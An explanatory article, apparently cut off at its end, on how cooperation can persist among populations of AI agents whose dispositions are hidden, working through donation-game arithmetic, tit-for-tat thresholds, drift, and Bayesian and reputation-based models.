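# Cooperation in mixed populations of AI agents whose dispositions are hidden

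## What are mixed populations, conditional cooperators and opaque dispositions?

In evolutionary game theory, a mixed population is a large group of agents that interact with one another and follow different rules of conduct. Some help anyone they meet, some help nobody, and some help only partners they believe are helpers too. Biologists developed the theory in the 1970s to study conflict among animals, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers later applied it to human societies. AI agents are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The same questions now arise for them because companies have begun to let their agents deal with agents owned by others.

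Whether cooperation can last in a mixed population depends on how many agents cooperate conditionally and how well those agents can tell what kind of agent they face. An agent's disposition is its standing tendency to act in a certain way towards certain partners. A partner can at best observe acts, and the same act of help can come from different dispositions. The helper may help everybody, or it may help only cooperators and have mistaken this partner for one.

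### The donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperation is difficult. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, define the game by a ranking of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. A player who defects against a cooperator earns T, two cooperators earn R each, two defectors earn P each, and a cooperator whose partner defects earns S. Since T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

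The donation game is a simple version of this. Each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b greater than c, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In the running example b is 3 and c is 1. One can picture the software agents of two firms, each able to spend a minute of computing time on a query from the other and so save it three minutes. One agent's earnings are then:

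| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2 | −1 |
| Agent does not help | 3 | 0 |

Refusing earns exactly 1 more than helping, whether the other agent helps or refuses. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting can be larger or smaller against a cooperator than against a defector. In the donation game, a population's average earnings, suitably scaled, also equal the rate at which its members cooperate, as Nowak points out in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026). In this example, each act of help adds 2 to the population's total earnings.

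Suppose an agent knows nothing about its partner, though it may know the population well. Let x be the share of agents that help. The agent earns 3x − 1 on average by helping and 3x by refusing. If nine in ten agents help, it earns 1.7 by helping and 2.7 by refusing, and if only one in ten helps, it earns −0.7 by helping and 0.3 by refusing. Refusing earns 1 more whatever x is, so learning that more of the population helps gives the agent no reason to help.

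Nowak argues that selection opposes cooperation unless some mechanism favours it. He defines a mechanism as a structure of interaction that improves cooperators' chances, and he singles out repetition and reputation as the two for humans. Reading a partner's disposition before acting may be another such mechanism, but it can work only if some agents make their help depend on what they read.

### Kinds of agents

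A conditional cooperator cooperates with partners it believes are cooperators and defects against the rest. Its belief about a partner can be wrong. A defector never helps any partner. An unconditional cooperator helps every partner, including defectors.

A commitment type follows one fixed strategy regardless of what it earns. An agent can be a commitment type and also belong to another category. For example, a program hard-coded to refuse all requests is both a defector and a commitment type, but a defector that would start helping as soon as helping earned it more is only a defector. A calculating agent estimates what it would earn from each act and chooses the act that earns more. In a single donation game against a partner that responds to nothing about it, a calculating agent refuses to help, so it looks exactly like a defector. The two can be told apart only when the agent's conduct,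 or something a partner can detect about the agent, changes what the agent receives.

### How the shares change

To ask whether cooperation lasts, one needs a rule for how the mix changes over time. The usual choice is replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set out the mathematics. With only two types, of which the first has share x, the equation reduces to

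rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (earnings of the first type − earnings of the second).

Whether x rises or falls depends only on which type earns more. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when either type is rare.

In the running example, this means that the share of unconditional cooperators falls from any starting point short of 100%, because they always earn 1 less than defectors. Average earnings are 2x, where x is the cooperators' share, so they fall too. A population that starts with 99% cooperators earns 1.98 per agent at first and ends up earning zero, even though each agent that switched to defection gained by switching when it did.

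The equation doesn't require genes, and Hofbauer and Sigmund list learning and copying alongside inheritance as ways for a strategy to spread. Among AI agents, a strategy would spread when a firm copies a set-up that has earned well elsewhere, or when a developer trains a model further on its most successful runs. The equation fits these cases only loosely, because it assumes that agents meet at random and that the population is infinitely large, with shares that change smoothly. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which tests language-model agents in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, observes that the agents in an interaction often already run on the same model family. An update to one widely used model could therefore change a large part of the population overnight, in whichever direction the developer pushed it.

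A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a small number of agents using another strategy cannot displace it. An invader must not earn more against the established strategy than the established strategy earns against itself. If the two earn the same, the established strategy must earn more against the invader than the invader earns against its own kind. Defection is stable against unconditional cooperators because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1, while defectors earn 0 against each other.

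Stability of this kind protects a population only against small numbers of invaders. Hofbauer and Sigmund call the share that invaders must exceed to spread the "invasion barrier". They also show that a population of two types has three possible outcomes, unless both types always earn the same. One type may take over from every starting mix, as defectors do above. The two types may settle into a stable mixture. Or the population may be bistable, which means that one type takes over, but which one depends on the starting mix.

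The important pattern for conditional cooperators is bistability, in which a population made up entirely of either type stays that way and recovers from small disturbances. Between these two states lies a mixture at which both types earn the same payoff. This mixture is also a resting point, but an unstable one, because a slight surplus of either type raises that type's payoff, which makes it grow and increases the surplus. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) describes the same pattern for the stag hunt, a game in which joining a hunt benefits a player only if the other player joins too.

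Conditional cooperators can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something much like a stag hunt. As their share of the population rises, they gain more from meeting one another and lose less from helping defectors by mistake. Above a threshold share, x*, they earn more than defectors, and below it they earn less.

### The threshold share

Two probabilities describe how well a conditional cooperator can read other agents' dispositions. Let p be the probability that it helps another conditional cooperator, and q the probability that it helps a defector. Dispositions are transparent when p is 1 and q is 0. They are opaque when p equals q, since the agent then treats both kinds alike. In between they are translucent, a term from the philosopher David Gauthier.

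The rest is arithmetic on two standard assumptions, random pairing and a population of only two types. With probability x a conditional cooperator meets its own kind. It then receives b with probability p and pays c with probability p, which makes p(b − c) on average. With probability 1 − x it meets a defector, receives nothing, and pays c with probability q. A defector receives b with probability q when it meets a conditional cooperator, and nothing otherwise. So

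conditional cooperators earn x·p(b − c) − (1 − x)·q·c,

defectors earn x·q·b.

Subtract the second line from the first and collect the terms in x. The conditional cooperators' advantage is

x(b − c)(p − q) − qc.

Set this to zero and solve for x:

x* = qc / ((b − c)(p − q)).

The numerator is a conditional cooperator's average loss when it meets a defector. The denominator contains the surplus from mutual help and the difference between the reading rates. In the running example, the formula simplifies to q / (2(p − q)). The last two columns below give earnings per meeting in a population split evenly between the types.

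| p | q | Threshold share x* | Conditional cooperators earn at x = 50% | Defectors earn at x = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% (any share is enough) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | about 6% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | about 17% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When agents read each other well, conditional cooperators can take over from a small minority. But even if they need to make up only 6% of the population to spread, defection is still evolutionarily stable, because a handful of conditional cooperators in a large population hardly ever meet each other and still lose a little to the defectors they misread. Defection stops being stable only when q is exactly zero, because conditional cooperators then lose nothing to defectors and gain whenever they find each other.

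The threshold x* rises steeply as agents get worse at telling the types apart, and it reaches 100% while they can still do so to some degree. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, conditional cooperators who meet only one another earn 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 each, and a single defector among them also earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If agents get any worse at telling the types apart, a defector does better even when everyone else is a conditional cooperator. In general, x* is below 100% only if p/q is greater than b/(b − c), which is 1.5 in the running example. The required ratio falls to about 1.11 if the benefit b is 10 and rises to 3 if b is 1.5.

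When the rates are equal, the term containing x drops out of the advantage, leaving −qc. This is the fixed gap from the donation game, scaled down by how often the agent helps. Opacity therefore removes the threshold entirely, so conditional cooperators never earn more, whatever their share of the population or the size of the benefit b.

The formula also shows that wrongly helping defectors raises the threshold more than wrongly refusing cooperators does. For example, consider two populations in which the gap between p and q is 0.6. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 the threshold is 25%, and with p = 0.7 and q = 0.1 it is about 8%. Better discrimination between cooperators and defectors lowers the threshold, but general wariness does not, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of p to q. Halving both rates leaves x* unchanged and halves everyone's earnings.

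Both assumptions can fail. If agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance (assortment), cooperators do better even when no agent detects another's disposition. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes this effect under weak selection with a coefficient σ, which measures the extra weight on meetings between like agents. Cooperation is favoured over defection when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). The ratio in the running example is 3, so σ has to exceed 2. As σ falls towards 1, the required ratio grows without limit. Adding other kinds of agents also changes the calculation. The formula with p and q treats them as constants, which favours cooperators, since every defector would benefit from a higher q.

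### What a disposition is in an AI agent

Formal models give each agent a type, a label that determines its conduct, but an AI agent has no such label. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a combination of several parts. A language model takes instructions and plans. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" adds tools, memory and other services. The agent's conduct therefore depends on the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its deployer's instructions, and its context, which is everything it has read during the task, including its partner's messages.

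Differences in the weights alone can produce different habits. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents whose tasks depended on one another. Each agent had a place to store intermediate results, which was described to it as a convenience for its own use, and none was told that other agents existed. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never stored an intermediate result there in 100 trial worlds. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 9 of 50, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano agents did so in all of theirs. The two Claude models, which come from the same developer, still differed when both had the same effort setting. Storing a result is not cooperation in the sense of the donation game, because the agents did not know that anyone else would benefit. But the result suggests that a model can have a standing habit that nobody asked for, and that the developer's name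 is a poor guide to it.

Reid and colleagues report, however, that language models are sensitive to small changes in how a prompt is worded. Two agents with identical weights may then differ in disposition because their owners wrote different instructions, and one agent may treat similar partners differently because of a small difference in wording. An AI agent's disposition is therefore best understood as the pattern of acts that a given combination of weights, standing instructions and tools would produce across partners and situations. Some agents may barely have a disposition. If rewording a request is enough to flip an agent from helping to refusing, even a perfect reader would predict it badly, and p and q would move closer together because of the agent's inconsistency rather than the reader's errors.

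A partner normally sees none of the ingredients of an agent's disposition. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other and hand over tasks. According to Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, agents should be able to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* refers to "potentially opaque AI agent systems" and lets them exchange information without access to each other's internal state. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a partner receives a card, a task number and the states the task passes through. The card lists the agent's identity, abilities, address and authentication method. None of that reveals how the agent treats a partner it could exploit. Firms also have commercial reasons to keep their instructions and tools private.

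In the specification, "opaque" means that an agent's internals are hidden, but in the donation game it means the stronger condition that p equals q. Hidden internals make p and q more likely to be equal but don't guarantee it, because a partner might still learn something about the agent from its messages, its record with others, or the fact that both run on the same model.

An agent's disposition can also be opaque to the developer of its model. The developer holds the weights and can run the model through thousands of staged encounters, which no trading partner can do, but holding the weights is not the same as knowing the disposition. Reid and colleagues call the unreliabilities of language models "scientifically difficult to characterise", but they are referring to faults such as fabricated answers and lost threads, so the remark bears only indirectly on how an agent treats its partners.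 Knowledge is also split between companies, because the developer may never see a customer's instructions and the customer usually cannot inspect the weights.

A disposition may be hidden from everyone except the developer, or from the developer too, and the two cases affect the calculation differently. The rates p and q describe what partners can tell, so a developer's knowledge affects them only if it reaches partners in a form they have reason to believe. A developer that knows the disposition could in principle separate p from q through disclosure or certification. If the developer can't tell either, it has nothing reliable to disclose, and the share x is uncertain too. A company could then release a great many agents without knowing whether they would put the population above or below the threshold.

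## How many conditional cooperators are needed when the same agents meet repeatedly?

An agent that cannot see a partner's disposition can still deal with the partner and observe how it acts. Suppose that after each exchange, the two firms' agents from the running example meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten rounds at w = 0.9 and two at w = 0.5. Neither agent knows which round will be the last.

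The best-known conditional cooperator is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies what its partner did in the round before. It became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, but that record is a weak argument for it. Researchers later ran more than 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments, and strategies that had excelled in Axelrod's set-up often failed against a wider range of opponents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025). Tit-for-tat is useful here because its threshold is easy to work out.

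### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Take a population that contains only tit-for-tat agents and defectors. Two tit-for-tat agents help each other in every round, so p = 1. A tit-for-tat agent that meets a defector helps it in the first round and never again. The first round makes up a fraction 1 − w of an average encounter, so q = 1 − w. With these two rates, the general formula for the threshold share becomes

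x* = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)),

which in the running example is (1 − w)/(2w).

| Continuation probability w | Average number of rounds | q | Threshold share x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 100% |

Below w = 1/3 there is no threshold, and defectors earn more whatever the mix. In general, w has to exceed c/b.

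In the first round, the tit-for-tat agent treats everyone alike, so dispositions are effectively opaque. From the second round on, it tells the two types apart perfectly. Repetition thus lets an agent learn a hidden disposition, but the agent loses one act of help to every defector it meets. This loss is spread over many rounds if the encounter is long, but a short encounter may end before the agent can use what it has learned.

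Richer simulations also show that cooperation depends on the number of rounds. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), populations whose members could react only to their own partners mostly ended up defecting when w was 0.5. The cooperative strategy was more robust than constant defection when there were many rounds, but less robust when there were few.

### Clusters of cooperators

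A single tit-for-tat agent in a large population of defectors falls below even a 5.6% threshold. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton (1981) argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that the first cooperators could overcome this problem if they arrived in a cluster and interacted with one another more often than they would by chance.

They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 (in the order T, R, P, S) and w = 0.9. Over an average encounter of ten rounds, two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector gets 5 once and 1 nine times, which makes 14, and the tit-for-tat agent gets 9. Under random pairing, tit-for-tat earns more if

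30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x),

and this holds when x is above 1/17, or about 5.9%.

If tit-for-tat newcomers arrive in a cluster so small that an ordinary defector hardly ever meets one, the right-hand side of the inequality changes, because defectors earn just 10. Let k be the fraction of a newcomer's encounters that are with other newcomers. Tit-for-tat then does better if 30k + 9(1 − k) > 10, so k must exceed 1/21, or a little under 5%. The running example with w = 0.9 gives the same threshold.

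The fraction 1/17 is a share of the whole population, while 1/21 is a share of the newcomers' own encounters. Fifty agents among a million could therefore meet the second condition if one in twenty of their encounters were with each other, which seems easy enough for the agents of a single firm or a few partner firms.

Clustering does not help defectors in this way. In a population of tit-for-tat agents who earn 30 with each other, a defector earns 14 with a tit-for-tat agent and 10 with another defector, so defectors earn less than the tit-for-tat agents however much they cluster.

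### Small populations and the one-third law

Replicator dynamics assumes an infinite population, in which a strategy below its threshold can only shrink. In a finite population, tit-for-tat can drift past its threshold by luck, if a few agents using it happen to meet each other or their owners happen to get copied.

*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and Fudenberg, 2004) calculates the probability that tit-for-tat spreads from a single agent to a whole population of N agents in which all the others initially defect. If earnings had no effect on which agents are copied, this probability would be 1/N. In a large population where earnings only weakly affect copying, the probability exceeds 1/N when x*, the share of tit-for-tat agents above which they earn more than defectors, is below one third. Biologists call this the one-third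 law.

The fraction comes from averaging the cooperators' advantage over every share they pass through during a takeover, from nearly zero to one. The advantage at each share speeds or slows the takeover, but low shares matter more because every attempt passes through them and most get no further. When selection is weak, the weight on share x is proportional to 1 − x, and the average share with those weights is exactly 1/3. The advantage is linear in x, so its weighted average equals its value at x = 1/3. This value is positive if the advantage crosses zero at a lower share, that is, if x* < 1/3. In the running example, this requires w > 0.6, or more than two and a half rounds on average.

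One test is whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors exceeds 1/N. Another is whether that chance exceeds a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) derives a separate condition for each test. With tit-for-tat and defectors under weak selection, the second test requires x* to be below one half. At w = 0.55, for example, x* is about 41%, so tit-for-tat passes the second test. A lone tit-for-tat agent's chance of taking over is below 1/N, but a lone defector's chance among tit-for-tat agents is even lower.

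### One half in the laboratory

One half is also relevant when the players are people who choose their strategies. A player who has no idea whether the partner will play tit-for-tat or defect throughout might give each a probability of one half. If x* is below 50%, tit-for-tat is then the better choice, and game theorists call it risk dominant.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a criterion that amounts to the same thing. Let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating alone, both measured in units of the surplus that two cooperators earn over two defectors. Players should cooperate, on this criterion, once the continuation probability exceeds

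(g + l) / (1 + g + l).

An older criterion, g/(1 + g), tests only whether cooperation could be an equilibrium and leaves out what a lone cooperator loses. In the running example, g and l are both 1/2. The older criterion gives 1/3, and at that value the threshold share in the table above is 100%. The newer criterion gives 1/2, where the threshold share is 50%.

The newer criterion has done better in experiments. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2011 laboratory data contradicted the older criterion and fitted the newer one. In the paper's own online experiment, 1,847 participants each played ten repeated games. The critical continuation probability for the game's payoffs was about 0.58, and the experimenters used probabilities of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85. By the arithmetic above, the threshold shares of conditional cooperators are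 roughly 92%, 56% and 14%.

People followed the criterion only loosely. Cooperation rose at each step, even between the two lower values, which are both below the critical point, and many participants cooperated even at 0.4. A learning algorithm trained to maximise its own earnings against imitations of human players followed the criterion exactly, without having been told about the theory. It opened with cooperation when the criterion was met and with defection otherwise. The test is limited because it used one set of payoffs and a single value above the critical point, and Blonski had helped to devise the criterion. Still, it suggests that calculating agents who are unsure of their partners behave as if they needed half the population to be conditional cooperators, even where a much higher threshold would leave cooperation possible in principle.

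The participants also cooperated less with an algorithm that imitated human play than with actual humans, and even less with the profit-maximising one. The imitator was designed to play as the humans did, so the label alone reduced cooperation. Some people defect in every round even when further rounds are very likely. *Facing the Grim Truth*, which describes an experiment with robot partners whose strategy was known, cautions against calling this a mistake, because people differ in what they believe about their partners' strategies.

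### Errors and the price of forgiveness

So far, every agent has done what it intended. Now suppose that one of two tit-for-tat agents fails to help because a server times out. Its partner refuses in the next round, the first agent refuses in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another error occurs. That error may restore mutual help or leave both refusing. Over a long enough encounter, each agent helps only half the time, however rare the errors are, and earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2.

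Generous tit-for-tat avoids this because it has a fixed probability of forgiving a refusal and helping the partner anyway. Mutual help then recovers quickly after an error, and p stays close to 1. But the agent also forgives defectors, so in a long encounter q is roughly the probability of forgiving. If the agent forgives one refusal in ten, the threshold share in the running example is 5.6%. If it forgives one in three, the threshold is 25%, and at two in three it reaches 100%.

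Another remedy is win-stay lose-shift, in which an agent repeats its last act after a good result (2 or 3) and switches after a bad one (−1 or 0). After an error, two such agents return to mutual help within a couple of rounds. Against a defector, however, the agent switches after every round, so it helps in every other round. That makes q one half and the threshold share 50%, even if the encounter lasts forever.

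An agent that overlooks accidents has to overlook some defection too, because a single refusal looks the same in both cases. This trade-off gets worse with a lot of noise. *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010) simulated players who could use previous moves to plan later ones. The players evolved to cooperate if they could predict their opponents well enough, and to defect otherwise.

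### Drift and the return of defectors

Defectors die out in a population above its threshold, but their absence also removes the selection pressure that kept the share of tit-for-tat agents stable. Tit-for-tat agents and unconditional cooperators then behave identically and earn the same payoff, so the share of tit-for-tat agents drifts.

In a mixture of tit-for-tat agents and unconditional cooperators, defectors can return if the share of tit-for-tat agents, y, falls below c/(wb). Everyone in the mixture earns b − c per round. A lone defector gets b in every round from unconditional cooperators but only in the first round from tit-for-tat agents, for an average of b(1 − wy) per round. This is more than b − c when y is below the threshold.

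At w = 0.9 in the running example, tit-for-tat needs only 5.6% of the population to displace defectors, but 37% to keep them out once everyone else helps unconditionally. As encounters get longer, the first threshold falls towards zero, but the second never falls below c/b, or one third. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), summarising a book by the mathematician Karl Sigmund, also puts the boundary at c/b. If a population starts with a larger share of reciprocators than this, the defectors die out, leaving mostly reciprocators and some unconditional cooperators.

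A small, steady supply of defectors slows the drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation. A defector can exploit tit-for-tat only once but can exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round, so tit-for-tat gets a higher payoff while some defectors remain. This may partly explain a result in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, which simulates populations where new strategies appear by random mutation. With 500 or 1,000 agents, the average time that a population stayed cooperative held steady or rose as mutation became more frequent. It fell only at very high mutation rates, where cooperation declined sharply.

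A population of AI agents could shift towards unconditional help quickly, and through deliberate training rather than chance. A developer might train its agents to refuse less often because refusals annoy customers and seem unnecessary when no agent has defected recently.

### Why no strategy is stable

This kind of drift is a special case of a broader result. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable if further rounds are likely enough. Lorberbaum (1994) extended the result to strategies that randomise.

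*The Evolution of Reciprocity* (André, 2010) explains the mechanism. Any established strategy includes instructions for situations that never arise while everyone uses it. Tit-for-tat's instruction to punish defection, for example, goes unused when every agent plays tit-for-tat, because nobody defects. A strategy's "twin" differs from it only in such unused instructions, so unconditional cooperation is a twin of tit-for-tat. Whether the twin gains or loses depends entirely on which rare strategies appear and trigger those instructions.

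Suppose the rare strategy is suspicious tit-for-tat, which refuses in the first round and afterwards copies its partner. When it meets tit-for-tat, the two agents take turns refusing. At w = 0.9 in the running example, tit-for-tat earns about 0.9 per round from this partner, while an unconditional cooperator earns 1.7 because it keeps cooperating after the first refusal. The share of unconditional cooperators therefore grows. Once it is high enough, suspicious tit-for-tat does better than every other strategy, since it earns 2.1 per round against unconditional cooperators. Neither suspicious tit-for-tat nor unconditional cooperation could have invaded alone.

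Biologists call it an indirect invasion when a harmless strategy spreads first and opens the way for another. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* connects the theory with computer simulations. Constant defection is no safer from indirect invasion than tit-for-tat. Among defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat also defects in every round, so it can spread by chance, and a strategy that starts by cooperating can then prosper.

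André concludes from this that punishing a defection makes sense only if the defection predicts more defections. A partner that refused once might keep defecting, or it might go straight back to helping. Many models in which reciprocity is stable exclude the second case by allowing only strategies that remember one round. Such strategies fall into fixed types whose past acts reveal what they will do next. Reciprocity is stable in those models because they assume that agents have simple, consistent dispositions. Whether that assumption fits AI agents is an open question, since their behavior can change with the wording of a prompt.

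His own proposal drops the fixed types. He assumes that each agent's payoffs change over time, so that cooperating with a given partner is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not, and that only the agent knows which. A refusal then indicates that cooperation isn't currently worthwhile for the partner, and responding to that makes sense even if everyone follows the same strategy.

Populations can keep losing cooperation and still spend most of their time cooperating. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that strategies able to sustain full cooperation exist for every length of memory, and that simulated evolution strongly favours them.

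In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied finite populations with three strategies, constant defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and subtracted a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff because it is more complicated. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection, but it spent unequal time at each stage. Tit-for-tat replaces defectors fairly easily and defectors replace unconditional cooperators very easily, whereas unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat only by something close to pure chance. If mutations are rare, the population can spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat in the long run, even though constant defection is the only one of the three strategies that does strictly better against itself than the other two do against it.

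### When hidden dispositions help

In the models above, hidden dispositions hurt cooperators, who lose payoff in identifying each defector. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) describes a situation in which hidden dispositions help cooperators.

Two calculating agents play a game that both know will last exactly 1,000 rounds. If each also knows that the other is calculating, they never cooperate. Cooperating in round 1,000 can't lead to cooperation later, so both refuse. Nothing that happens in round 999 can then change round 1,000, so both refuse there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

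Suppose each agent thinks there is a small chance that the other is a commitment type, a program that plays tit-for-tat regardless of what it earns. If a calculating agent departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals that it is not a commitment type, and cooperation then collapses. If it copies tit-for-tat, its partner has a reason to keep helping. Two calculating agents therefore help each other for most of the game and start to defect only near the end. The number of rounds of cooperation they lose has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game.

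The arithmetic is easier with a harsher commitment type called Grim, which helps until its partner first refuses and then never helps again. Let e be the chance that the partner is Grim and n the number of rounds left, and suppose nobody has refused yet.

- If the agent refuses now, it earns at most 3, and both sides refuse from then on.
- If it keeps helping until the partner refuses, it earns 2n against Grim, and at worst loses 1 against a calculating partner. On average it earns at least 2ne − (1 − e).

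Helping is better when the second amount exceeds 3, which happens when n is greater than (4 − e)/(2e). If e = 5%, n must be at least 40 rounds. If e = 1%, n must be at least 200, so in a game of 1,000 rounds two calculating agents help each other in at least the first 800. This bound is cautious, so cooperation could last longer. The calculation is more complicated with tit-for-tat in place of Grim, because an agent that has defected can restore cooperation by helping once while its partner refuses.

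A share of 1% is far below most of the thresholds in the table above, and the other 99% of agents would defect in a single game. The result depends on dispositions being hidden. If everyone could see who was calculating, two calculating agents would refuse to help each other from the first round, and only the few committed agents could sustain cooperation. The result also depends on which commitment type the agents think they might meet. A small chance of meeting a program that always refuses gives a calculating agent no reason to help, because it can gain nothing from that program or from being mistaken for it.

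### Inferring a partner's type from play

Tit-for-tat reacts to its partner's last act and has no model of the partner. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that does infer its partner's disposition, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It adds to its own payoff its partner's payoff multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to the partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. One of the paper's illustrations is the running example, in which a donor gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3. The agent then helps if 3 times that probability exceeds 1, which means the probability must be above one third.

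The agent starts with a 50% belief that its partner is a fellow reciprocator, so it helps a stranger. In the basic version, it splits the other 50% equally between a selfish type and an altruistic type that helps everybody. After each act, it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance of error. With an error rate of 2.5%, a single unprovoked refusal cuts the belief that the partner is a fellow reciprocator from 50% to about 2%, and the agent stops helping. Unlike tit-for-tat, which doesn't distinguish provoked from unprovoked refusals, the agent lowers its belief much less when the refusal follows its own, because a fellow reciprocator might well have retaliated.

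Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then let the types compete in populations of ten, in games whose costs and benefits changed from round to round. With fewer than three rounds per pair, the selfish type won. From three rounds on, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type, and in games of nine rounds it stayed ahead of the selfish type if fewer than about 30% of acts were errors. It also competed against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and other strategies in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. When it was left out, constant defection prevailed in most conditions, except those with few errors or large benefits. Adding it let cooperation survive more errors, shorter games and smaller benefits.

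These results give long-run shares, not a threshold share, so they can't be added directly to the table for tit-for-tat. The simulated agents' list of possible types also included every type in the population, an advantage that real agents may lack. The simulations therefore don't show whether an agent would cope with a partner of a type it had never considered.

Unusually, the Bayesian Reciprocator stops helping a partner once it is confident that the partner helps everybody, because it cares only about its own type. This should slow the drift described above, because unconditional cooperators would no longer earn the same as reciprocators. However, the agent is slow to identify unconditional cooperators. It can recognize a selfish partner within a few rounds, but a reciprocator and an unconditional cooperator both keep helping, so they look alike until an error or conflict makes them act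 differently.

An agent can also recognise copies of itself without any beliefs about types. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies in pairs and trained others by simulated evolution. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening series of moves that a copy of the same strategy would answer correctly. A handshake identifies a program but gives little information about its disposition, so an agent that relies on one may reject a willing cooperator because it runs different code.

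The physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel rely even more on recognition in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). In older models of the single prisoner's dilemma, each agent has the same probability of cooperating with every partner. They let this probability differ from partner to partner, and high levels of cooperation evolved without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. Morozov told Nautilus, in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), that each player in the model earns 10 points for mutual cooperation, a player who cheats a cooperator earns 20, and the cheated player loses 10. This is a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, so its benefit-to-cost ratio is 2, compared with 3 in the running example.

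The press coverage makes the result sound more general than it is. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* carries a university text claiming that cooperative populations consistently outcompeted selfish ones. But BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* reproduces a figure caption from the study that describes two populations over 2,000 generations, and while one tipped into near-total cooperation, the other collapsed. Morozov also describes long plateaus that end in upheaval when a new mutant begins to outcompete the dominant group. He says that if a group becomes popular with everyone else and spreads, the outcome depends on whether its members cooperate with each other, and that if they don't, the society eventually collapses.

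The model also depends on assumptions about information. According to the abstract, agents must recognise their opponents consistently over multiple encounters. In the terms used here, recognition lets p rise above q, and the simulations assume reliable recognition from the start. Morozov says that agents might try to hide their recognisable features or blur them with noise, but he leaves that case to future research.

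## How many are needed when agents meet once and can partly read each other?

An agent playing tit-for-tat learns what its partner is like by risking one act of help. When agents meet only once, a conditional cooperator has to judge its partner before either of them acts. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on the claim that people judge well enough for this to work. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that someone who cares only about their own gain should become a "constrained maximizer", his name for a conditional cooperator, rather than a "straightforward maximizer", who picks whichever act benefits them most given what others do. A straightforward maximizer therefore always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma.

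### Gauthier's condition

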